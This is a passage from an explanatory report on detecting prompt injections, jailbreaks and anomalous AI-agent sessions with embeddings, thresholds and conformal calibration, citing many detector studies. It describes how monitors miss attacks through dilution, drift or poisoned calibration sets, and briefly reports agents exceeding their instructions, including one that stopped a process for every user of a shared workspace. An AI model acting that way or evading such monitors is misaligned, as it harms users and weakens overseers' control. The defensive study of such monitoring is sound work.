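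The difference arises partly because an encoder processes all the words together, so one sentence can change the vectors of the others. Position also matters. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found that a weighted sum of separate sentence embeddings explained about 88% of the variation in a document's embedding, and that earlier sentences tended to get more weight. They also inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents. When this text made up 20% of the new document, the averaging model would predict a cosine of 0.970 between the new document's embedding and the original's. The table groups their encoders by how they represent word order.

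| Method for word order | Placeholder at the start | Placeholder at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary positions | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Linear biases (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

In the averaging model, the cosine would be 0.819 if 41% of the text were unrelated, not 20%. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar bias in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one collection, the embedding of a full text had a cosine of 0.87 with its opening, 0.75 with its middle and 0.73 with its end.

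Truncation is a more extreme form of the same problem. Every encoder has a maximum input length, and software often cuts off the end of a longer text. If the limit is 512 tokens and a document has 2,000, about three quarters of it has no effect on the score. The shop should check whether its software truncates text without warning.

A longer limit doesn't remove dilution. *Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search could find the document containing a particular fact. At 4,000 tokens, encoding the whole document worked as well as encoding it in chunks and averaging the results. At 32,000 tokens, whole-document encoding found the right document 8% of the time, and averaging the chunks found it more than 64% of the time. Averaging was good enough for search, where the right document only has to rank above the others, but an anomaly score based on that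 average would still dilute one odd chunk. In *SkillRep* (2026), a study of how agents search for instructions on carrying out tasks, deleting the words that matched a request lowered the similarity of the best-matching section by 0.050 and that of the whole document by only 0.007.

### Scoring segments separately

The usual fix is to split each text into segments, score each segment and use the highest score for the whole text. In the delivery note, the odd sentence then scores 1 no matter how much ordinary text surrounds it.

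The price is more false alarms, because every segment is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless segment has a probability q of being flagged, and the N segments in a text are independent, the text's false positive rate is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With 20 segments and q = 1%, this is 18%. Segments from one text are rarely independent, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the same texts contain all the errors, to 20%, if no text contains more than one.

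*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a classifier trained on one family of prompt injections. The classifier scores overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the previous one. The table shows false positive rates at a fixed threshold. The predicted rates use the error rate per window from the 20-word texts and assume that errors in different windows are independent.

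| Words in harmless text | Windows | Predicted false positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | – | 6% |
| 100 | 18 | 45% | 31% |
| 250 | 48 | 80% | 58% |
| 500 | 98 | 96% | 86% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The measured rates are lower than predicted, probably because neighbouring windows share two thirds of their words, so the classifier tends to get them wrong together. It still ranked texts of the same length well, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every length, so the problem was using one threshold for all lengths.

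To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole text of N windows at α, Szczepaniak and colleagues give the rate for each window as 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). For 20 segments and a target of 1%, this is 0.05%, or one segment in 2,000. The shop would need many thousands of harmless segments to estimate this rate. It could more easily take the highest segment score in each of several hundred harmless texts of similar length and set the threshold from those maxima. This also accounts for overlap between segments.

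*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine injection detectors on long papers, CVs, email threads and code changes. One that used embeddings flagged none of the documents, injected or clean. Dilution could explain this, but so could a badly placed threshold. Splitting the documents into smaller segments lowered most detectors' miss rates but substantially raised their false positive rates, and no detector balanced the two well at any segment size.

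Another option is to compare each sentence with the rest of its text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) does this because fixed thresholds transfer poorly between subjects, sources and writing styles. It scores how well each sentence fits the user's instruction and how strongly it pushes to override that instruction, then measures how many standard deviations each score is from the text's average. This works poorly on short texts. If one sentence is odd and the other n − 1 have identical scores, the odd one is exactly √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average, however odd it is. That is 2 in a five-sentence email, so a threshold of 3 would never flag anything. A long harmless text, meanwhile, will often contain a sentence far from the average.

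Segments can also be too short to carry much meaning. In Lyu and colleagues' search tests, chunks of 128 tokens did slightly worse on average than one vector per document, while chunks of 1,024 did much better. The best size for anomaly detection may differ from the best size for search, so the shop should test several on its own texts. Splitting texts into segments also takes more storage. If 15,000 past texts have 20 segments each, a nearest-neighbour baseline holds 300,000 embeddings, or about 920 million numbers if each embedding has 3,072.

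### Text from documents and tools

*TraceAegis* (2025) attributes anomalies in agents' behaviour to two main sources, the user's prompt and the responses of tools. Each source needs its own baseline, because a sentence that is normal from one can be strange from the other. Customers often write "Please refund this order", but a courier has no reason to write it in a delivery note. If both sources shared a baseline, the sentence in the delivery note would have thousands of close neighbours among customers' requests and would not be flagged. It would stand out if it were compared only with other delivery notes.

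Thresholds also need to be set separately for different types of text, such as documents and tool outputs. Szczepaniak and colleagues' classifier did very well on documents but gave 4.5% of harmless tool outputs a score of at least 0.9999. No threshold could produce the intended false positive rate of 1%, and the nearest stricter one gave 0.1%. At that stricter threshold, injections succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% without any defence and 3.0% when 5% false positives were allowed.

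Even one source may need several thresholds if it comes in different formats. The text detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score. It has a separate threshold for each of three versions of a page: the HTML code, simplified text and the accessibility tree, which describes the page's structure for screen readers. With thresholds chosen to keep false alarms low, it flagged 0.83% of clean pages in HTML, 0.88% in simplified text and 1.24% as accessibility trees. This detector learned from labelled attacks, but one that compares pages with past pages would also have to deal with these differences in format.

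The detector must also receive the same text as the agent. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contain an instruction that is invisible on the page but appears when software extracts the text. A detector that checks only the visible page would miss this instruction. However, extraction discards the evidence that the text was hidden. Given only the extracted text, Meta's classifier PromptGuard caught 25% of the injected files. A detector that also used the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 injected files and flagged 4% of harmless ones, although its training and test files came from the same generator. The shop should score the exact text that enters the agent's context and check the original file separately for hidden text.

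### Prompts together with replies

Some prompts are hard to judge without the reply. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to "kill a child", which may concern violence or a child process in an operating system. The reply usually shows how the model interpreted the question. Replies can also help with deliberately garbled prompts, because the model may answer them in plain language.

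Joining the embeddings of a question and its reply can reveal an unusual pairing that neither embedding shows alone. Suppose parcel questions and parcel answers have the embedding (1, 0), while invoice questions and invoice answers have (0, 1). If the agent answers a parcel question with an invoice, the question and the reply each have an exact match in the baseline and score 0. The joined embedding is (1, 0, 0, 1), while the past pairs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Its cosine similarity to each past pair is 0.5, so the new pair scores 0.5.

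PROOD does not use a baseline of past conversations. For each unwanted category, such as "harmful or illegal", the language model LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that belong to it and 200 that do not. The model answers each prompt, and an encoder turns the prompt and the reply into embeddings P and R, which the method joins into one vector Z. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the pairs in the category, p₊, and another to the rest, p₋. The score is

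Λ(Z) = log [p₊(Z)/p₋(Z)]

PROOD keeps only the variance of each dimension and the covariance between matching dimensions of the prompt and the reply, because there are too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix reliably. A version that used the full matrix had an F1 of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unwanted prompts a detector catches and the share of its flags that are right.

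Tint used three test sets. TrustLLM has 560 questions, such as ones about today's weather, that need tools the model lacks. OR-Bench has ten categories and mixes toxic prompts with harmless ones on sensitive subjects. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, which Tint describes as disguised with junk text. Tint mainly compared its method with COOD, an earlier detector adapted to use only prompt embeddings, and with average cosine distance to examples of both classes.

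| Method | TrustLLM, F1 | OR-Bench, average F1 | AdvBench, F1 | AdvBench, AUROC | AdvBench, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.801 | 9.7% |
| COOD | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 7.8% |
| PROOD | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.979 | 2.1% |

Some of these figures are inconsistent. A detector that catches 95% of unwanted prompts at a false positive rate of 9.7% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.903 = 0.86, but the AUROC in the cosine row is 0.801. The COOD row has the same problem, so the size of PROOD's advantage is uncertain.

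Much of that advantage may also come from the statistical method rather than the replies. In a further comparison, Tint applied COOD's scoring formula to what appear to be the joined embeddings. F1 was 0.958, 0.912 and 0.922 on the three sets, so adding replies raised it by roughly 0.02 on the first two and 0.05 on AdvBench. Part of the gain on AdvBench could come from recognising refusals, since LLaMA 3 refuses many harmful requests. That would help least with harmful prompts the model fails to refuse, which are the most important to detect.

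If we group detectors by the data they learn from, PROOD belongs with classifiers trained on labelled examples, even though a language model wrote its examples. The shop could adapt the idea by storing past pairs of prompts and replies and flagging new pairs that are far from them, but Tint's experiments don't test this.

Using the reply in the score means waiting for the agent to produce it. PROOD reduces the delay by recalculating the score after each new token and stopping once it is 99% confident either way. If it has not reached that confidence after 20 tokens, it treats the prompt as normal, so it misses problems that start later in the reply. When a prompt is normal, the agent can keep the tokens it has already produced, so scoring adds little delay. However, an agent's first output may be a tool call instead of a sentence to the customer. The shop would have to hold back every refund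 and email until the score was ready, and include the proposed tool call in the text it scores.

### Sessions and sequences of tool calls

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent to change the email address on an account, then to send a copy of the last invoice, and then to issue a refund to a new card. The shop receives each of these requests every day, but rarely all three from the same customer within five minutes. A detector that scores each prompt separately cannot flag the combination.

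The simplest remedy is to add the user's earlier messages to each new one before scoring it. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* tested this with its embedding classifier on multi-turn conversations, flagging a conversation if any turn's score exceeded the threshold. Adding the history lowered the share of harmless conversations flagged from 51% to 22%, and the share of harmful ones missed from 6.3% to 4.2%.

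Dilution also returns as the conversation history grows. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that encodes each turn separately and then uses a small network to relate the turns. On 14,038 conversations, the system had an F1 of 0.94, 0.07 higher than that of the language model Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false positive rate.

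The same approach can be applied to an agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it takes to complete a task. Averaging the steps' embeddings dilutes an odd step and loses the order, so looking up an address and then sending an email gives the same average as the reverse. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested three standard anomaly detectors on such averages, with 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three invalid steps. The detectors had F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.69, while flagging every trajectory would have scored 0.63. For two of them, the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine, anomalies were no more common among the flagged trajectories than in the whole test.

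Advani's own model was trained on 5,752 normal trajectories. It processes the step embeddings in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the sequence from those numbers. It is also trained to place each trajectory near its own task and away from other tasks. On a validation set, the F1 was 0.75 with reconstruction alone, 0.82 with task matching alone and 0.92 with both. The improvement over averaging therefore comes from matching trajectories to tasks as well as from keeping the steps in order.

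The full model also scored 0.92 on the main test. It caught 86% and 92% of the trajectories in two outside collections, but these contained only failed or attacked trajectories, so they can't be used to measure the false positive rate. F1 fell from 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more, a milder form of dilution. Advani attributes the drop to compressing a long sequence into 128 numbers.

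*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) detects an attack and locates the steps involved. It turns each step's reasoning, tool call and result into an embedding, and adds four features for information that encoders capture poorly, such as whether a recipient is among the user's known contacts. A small network then classifies the whole trajectory and labels each step as harmless, the entry point of an injection, an action that serves the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted. An operator can use these labels to identify which actions to undo.

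The network was trained and tested on separate tasks from a collection of 12,536 labelled trajectories. It had an F1 of 0.983 and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked trajectories. It flagged none of 218 attacks that the agent had resisted, and 2.9% of harmless trajectories designed to look suspicious. But all the data came from one generator, and just looking up which identities appeared classified 86% of trajectories correctly. DriftNet could take this shortcut through its text embeddings, though not through its four extra features, so it may perform worse on real agents.

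A detector can also describe a session with features other than embeddings. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses features like those that banks use to detect fraud, such as repeated attempts, bursts of risky tool calls and the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside. It also checks whether an email recipient or file is missing from a profile of harmless sessions. Features that link several turns did nearly as well alone as the full detector. However, the researchers simulated four attack patterns and designed several of these features to capture them, so this result is weaker than it sounds.

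An unusual sequence of steps may also be a malfunction. *TrajAD* (2026) lists endless loops and redundant actions among agents' common errors, and each step can look plausible by itself.

Session baselines need a lot of data. With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, but 15,000 prompts in sessions of five make only 3,000 sessions, so many harmless sequences will be new. The shop could instead compare pairs of consecutive calls, since only 100 pairs are possible. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji similarly profiled programs by short sequences of system calls. This would miss connections between distant steps, so the shop would need separate checks for the few combinations it is most worried about, such as a new email address followed at any later point by a refund.

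A session score can prevent harm only if the shop calculates it before the harmful step. Scoring again at every step adds chances for a false alarm, as scoring every segment does. With ten steps and a false positive rate of 1% at each, nearly 10% of harmless sessions would trigger an alarm if the errors were independent. Scoring only before calls that move money or send data outside the shop would reduce the chances for a false alarm.

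## Setting the threshold and handling alarms

Suppose the shop has grown and its agent now receives 20,000 prompts a day, two of them malicious. If the threshold is slightly too low, those two will be hard to find among hundreds of false alarms, and if it is too high, the detector will miss them. ZEDD sets its threshold using a mixture model fitted to clean and injected texts, so it requires examples of attacks. The four methods below need only harmless prompts, or no data at all.

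### Four ways to choose a threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed cosine similarity. For example, the shop might flag every prompt whose similarity to its nearest neighbour is below 0.7. It can do this on the first day, but it can't know how many harmless prompts the detector will flag. A cutoff chosen for one encoder is also of little use with another.

A z-score measures how unusual an anomaly score s is compared with the scores of harmless prompts, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

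z = (s − μ)/σ

If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, 0.135% of them have a z-score above 3, which causes 27 false alarms a day. But anomaly scores often have a long upper tail. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the standard deviation is also 0.1, so a z-score of 3 corresponds to a score of 0.4. About 1.8% of harmless prompts exceed that, or 366 a day. For any distribution, the rate is at most 10%, or 2,000 false alarms a day.

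The percentile method requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The shop keeps some harmless prompts out of the baseline as calibration prompts, scores them, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses the 95th percentile for a jailbreak detector called FrameShield. At the shop, that would cause about 1,000 false alarms a day, so the 99.9th percentile is more realistic.

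A conformal p-value turns the same calibration scores into a probability-like number:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration prompts. Suppose there are nine, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.31. A new prompt that scores 0.25 has one calibration score above it, so p = 2/10 = 0.2. A prompt that scores 0.90 has none above it, so p = 1/10 = 0.1, the lowest possible value with nine calibration prompts. The shop flags a prompt when p is at or below its target false positive rate, α.

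| Method | Example of a rule | Harmless prompts needed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cosine | Flag if the cosine is below 0.7 | None | Unknown |
| Z-score | Flag if z is above 3 | Enough to estimate a mean and a standard deviation | 0.135% if scores follow a bell curve |
| Percentile | Flag above the 99.9th percentile | Preferably several thousand | Near 0.1% with a large, representative sample |
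| Conformal p-value | Flag if p is at most 0.001 | At least 999 | At most 0.1% on average, if the prompts are exchangeable |

### The conformal guarantee

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the guarantee for a new harmless prompt as

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

The false-alarm guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n calibration prompts and the new prompt is equally probable. If so, and ignoring ties, the new prompt's score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the highest. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure and not from the detector, so it holds however the detector calculates its scores. Even a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it, though it would catch only a share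 α of attacks.

With n calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration prompts. With fewer, the detector would never flag anything. With exactly 999, it flags a prompt only if its score is higher than every calibration score, so the threshold depends on a single calibration prompt.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms every day. With 999 calibration prompts and continuous scores, the chance that the shop's actual false positive rate exceeds 0.2% is (1 − 0.002)⁹⁹⁹, or 13.5%. The shop would then get more than 40 false alarms a day, instead of the expected 20, until it recalibrated. With 9,999 calibration prompts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024)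 attributes the problem to the shared calibration set, which tends to make the p-values too small or too large together.

Researchers often calibrate on smaller sets. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 harmless queries to set its threshold for a false positive rate of at most 1%. The threshold therefore depends on the one or two highest scores. If it equals the highest score, the true false positive rate still has a 13% chance of being above 2%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that remains valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but the detector may catch fewer anomalies with it.

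### Drift, adversaries and recalibration

Drift breaks exchangeability because new prompts no longer come from the same mixture as the calibration prompts. If questions about gift cards grow to 1% of traffic and the detector flags them all, the shop gets 200 extra false alarms a day, even if it calibrated the threshold carefully.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured a similar mismatch in jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state rather than embeddings of the prompt. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from the ToxicChat collection, one detector, MTK, had a false positive rate of 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. The small calibration set doesn't explain this, because thresholds set with equally small samples from ToxicChat produced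 lower rates. Dolly was also one source of MTK's reference examples, and Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered MTK's false positive rates to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector also caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, the average share caught across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Very small changes in the threshold had a large effect on some of these results. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, the share caught rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

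Attackers break exchangeability because they choose their prompts and may adjust them after seeing which ones get through. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many attacks pass. An attack in the calibration set can also raise the threshold. With 999 calibration prompts and a target of 0.1%, one high-scoring attack is enough, because the highest score sets the threshold. The shop can reduce this risk by reading its 20 highest-scoring calibration prompts before using them. It should remove only the malicious ones, because removing odd but harmless prompts would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

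The shop can use the p-values to tell when to recalibrate. If new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration set, about 10% should have p-values of 0.1 or less, 20% should have 0.2 or less, and so on. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) used this check on simulated particle-collision data and found that the calibration events didn't match the background events to be tested. The shop can run the check on ordinary traffic without labels, because only one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, too few to affect the result much. Of 1,000 recent prompts, about 100 should have p-values of 0.1 or less, and 150 would be a clear sign of drift. Detecting drift from p-values of 0.001 or less would take much longer, since the shop would expect only one in 1,000 prompts.

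When the check fails, the shop can replace old calibration prompts with recent ones or give them less weight. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes weighted thresholds that keep a form of false-alarm guarantee even when the data aren't exchangeable. Weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set. If the shop adds 100 prompts a day and halves each prompt's weight every 30 days, the total weight levels off at the equivalent of about 4,400 new prompts. Like updating the baseline, recalibration is risky because a threshold that adapts to a growing group of attacks will stop flagging them.

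### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose the detector catches 95% of malicious prompts and has a false positive rate of 2%. On an average day, it catches 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 attacks and flags 0.02 × 19,998 ≈ 400 harmless prompts. The share of alarms that are real is

1.9/(1.9 + 400) = 0.47%

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the same share of attacks caught, there are about 20 false alarms a day, and about 9% of alarms (1.9 of 21.9) are real. Catching every attack would barely change that percentage, because there are only two a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500, and a conformal threshold that strict would need at least that many calibration prompts.

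Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day, including 20 from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusive record and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson cited studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

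Tests of detectors for language models show the same effect. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of one prompt-injection detector's alarms were real when a tenth of the prompts were attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only 7.0% would be real. The kind of harmless activity matters as well. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) set the attack rate at 2% and found that 11.7% of one detector's alarms were real when the harmless activity was ordinary, but only 3.9% when it was hard to tell from an attack. The shop should therefore estimate its own false positive rate on a sample that includes complaints, pasted tracking records and other awkward prompts in their usual proportions.

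The shop can also limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of harmless prompts it flags. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m. It then flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, on average, at most a share q of the flagged prompts are false alarms, even though the p-values depend on the same calibration set. With m = 20,000 and q = 0.5, flagging two prompts requires both to have p-values of at most 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 calibration prompts. The procedure needs a whole batch of prompts, so running it at the end of the day helps staff find attacks but is too late to stop them.

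### Investigation time and missed attacks

In Abnormal AI's November 2026 survey, just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly, according to Help Net Security. At four hours each, 400 false alarms a day would take 1,600 hours of work, and 20 would take 80. This probably overstates the shop's workload, because the survey covered all kinds of anomalies and included the time needed to fix them. Staff might dismiss an obvious false alarm in two minutes, but 400 a day would still take more than 13 hours, compared with 40 minutes for 20. Survey respondents named false positives among the main obstacles to using behavioural baselines more widely.

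A stricter threshold saves staff time but usually lets more attacks through. Suppose a false alarm costs £2 in staff time, and that lowering the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1% reduces the share of attacks caught from 95% to 70%. The stricter threshold avoids 380 false alarms a day, saving £760, but misses an extra 0.5 attacks a day. It is cheaper only if a missed attack costs less than £1,520 on average. That may be true of attacks that target small refunds, but probably isn't true of those that target the customer list.

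These costs are hard to estimate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false positives interrupt legitimate work, reduce trust in the safeguard, and add operating costs. If a customer gives up after a refusal, the shop loses more than two minutes of staff time. The calculation also requires the share of attacks caught at each threshold, which the shop can't learn from harmless prompts.

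### One threshold or several

If a company runs several agents, a single threshold can give them very different false positive rates. Suppose an order agent and a general office assistant each receive 10,000 harmless prompts a day, and a shared threshold flags 1% of all 20,000. The assistant's prompts vary more, so it might account for all 200 false alarms, a rate of 2%. The order agent would have none, but the detector would miss any attack on it that looked less unusual than the assistant's strangest 2% of prompts.

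*Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a detector that compares a model's replies to test questions with normal replies. The detector flagged 92% of harmless replies to realistically varied inputs when it used one set of statistics for all questions. Comparing each reply only with normal replies to the same question reduced this to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack. Google's reliability engineers have a similar problem. According to Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*, a fixed threshold is hard to define for cloud customers with different workloads, and the engineers are adding alerts for departures from regular behaviour.

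Conformal p-values make separate thresholds easier to manage. If each agent has its own calibration set, the company can use a cutoff of 0.001 for every agent and expect a false positive rate of about 0.1% for each. But each agent then needs at least 999 calibration prompts, which would take 200 days to collect for an agent that receives five a day. The company could pool the calibration prompts of agents with similar jobs, or accept a higher false positive rate for agents that receive few prompts. At five prompts a day, a 2% rate produces an average of one false alarm every ten days.

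Thresholds can also depend on what the agent can do. The shop might accept a 1% false positive rate for checks before a refund, where a missed attack costs money, but only 0.05% for questions about opening hours. Each additional check adds false alarms, as scoring several segments of a text does, so the shop needs to count the total across all checks.

### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm can trigger a milder response than blocking the prompt. This does less harm when the alarm is false, so the shop can use a lower threshold.

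| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What happens to an attack | Possible use at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the prompt | Storage and perhaps later reading | It goes ahead, but staff can trace it | Questions about deliveries |
| Ask a second model to review it | A short delay and the cost of running the model | The model may stop it | Any flagged prompt that could lead to a tool call |
| Ask a person to approve the action | Minutes or hours of delay | The person may stop it | Large refunds and changes of email address |
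| Refuse | A customer goes without help | It fails | Sending customer data outside the shop |

Logging is the weakest response because the harm may be complete before anyone reads the log. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers a survey by the security company Trellix, in which security chiefs estimated that they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Stronger responses require controls that many organisations lack. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 17.5% of respondents to a Salt Labs survey could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly.

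Human approval is less reliable than it seems. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked them to approve its commands. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product, but the decline within sessions supports Axelsson's concern about frequent alarms. The shop should reserve human approval for a few actions and show the reviewer why the detector flagged each one.

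Refusing an action can also be less disruptive if the agent is allowed to try another approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a person. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

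Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to streams of jailbreak prompts, using conformal p-values to test whether the prompts come from a new kind of attack. Its detector averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if the average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. After an alarm, every prompt in the stream can go to stricter review. The shop could wait for several unusual prompts from one sender before restricting that sender. This would reduce isolated false alarms but would be too slow to stop an attack that succeeds with one prompt.

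### A cheap first pass followed by a reasoning model

Google introduced Agent Anomaly Detection in a private preview in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, statistical and small machine-learning models screen an agent's activity for outliers. In the second, a language model examines the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The third can analyse individual tool calls and their parameters.

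Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that lists a company's stock. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The system reports a critical finding with a probability of 95% and suggests limiting the user's access to the tool.

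The system analyses activity outside the live process, so it doesn't delay the agent, but the analysis may finish after a harmful call. An application can retrieve the findings and use them to block later tool calls. This would help against copying the stock catalogue, which takes many calls, but might come too late to stop a single refund.

Google's documentation doesn't disclose the first layer's features, models, thresholds or error rates. It also doesn't specify whether this layer uses prompt embeddings or how much normal activity it needs. The example depends on counts of tool calls, which don't require embeddings. The system therefore shows how an operator can arrange such a cascade, but not how well an embedding detector would perform as its first pass.

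The limits of any cascade follow from simple multiplication. Let t₁ be the share of attacks the first pass flags and f₁ its false positive rate. Let t₂ and f₂ be the shares of those real and false alarms that the second stage keeps. Then

share of attacks caught = t₁ × t₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Since t₂ can't exceed 1, the cascade never catches a larger share of attacks than its first pass. Suppose the shop's embedding detector catches 95% of attacks with a 2% false positive rate, and a reasoning model keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. The cascade catches 85.5% of attacks and cuts false alarms from 400 a day to 20. The embedding detector still misses an average of one attack every ten days, and even a perfect reasoning model wouldn't catch it because it never receives the prompt.

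Anthropic's measurements of a check with two language-model stages show this trade-off. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage that reasons about the flagged actions reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The harmless actions were 10,000 real tool calls by employees, but the dangerous ones were only 52 cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, so these miss rates are rough. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

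The first pass should therefore use a lower threshold than a detector working alone. If the shop accepted a 10% false positive rate to flag 99% of attacks, the reasoning model would have to review about 2,000 prompts a day, but the first pass would miss only one attack every 50 days. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged prompts adds little, since 200 reviews a day at the original threshold would find a missed attack about once in three years. Independent limits on the agent's tools help more, because a cap on refunds, for example, applies whether or not the detector flagged the prompt.

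### Alarm quality at Snowflake

In October 2026 the data company Snowflake published a review of 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal data. The detector's models analyse the sequence of requests, tool calls and results in a session for signs of misuse. They don't compare embeddings with past prompts, so the review's figures may not apply to a detector that does.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
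|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved case turned out to be real, only 8% of the flags would be correct. Snowflake doesn't present these results as the detector's accuracy in production, partly because the reviewers used a conservative standard. The review also covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many harmful ones the detector missed.

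Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that reviewers needed to know who had started a task, whether that person had permission and what the agent had done, and that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for this context.

Another Snowflake account describes a version that adds such information in a second stage. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions by security testers, the first stage flagged potentially risky activity by every participant. The system issued no alerts once it took into account what the testers had permission to do. In a separate trial on about 12,000 sequences of agent actions by engineering staff, it flagged three people. In one case, the problem was real, as an agent had stopped a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms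 caused by ordinary software development. Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 sequences a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day.

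## Whether an unusual prompt is a malicious one

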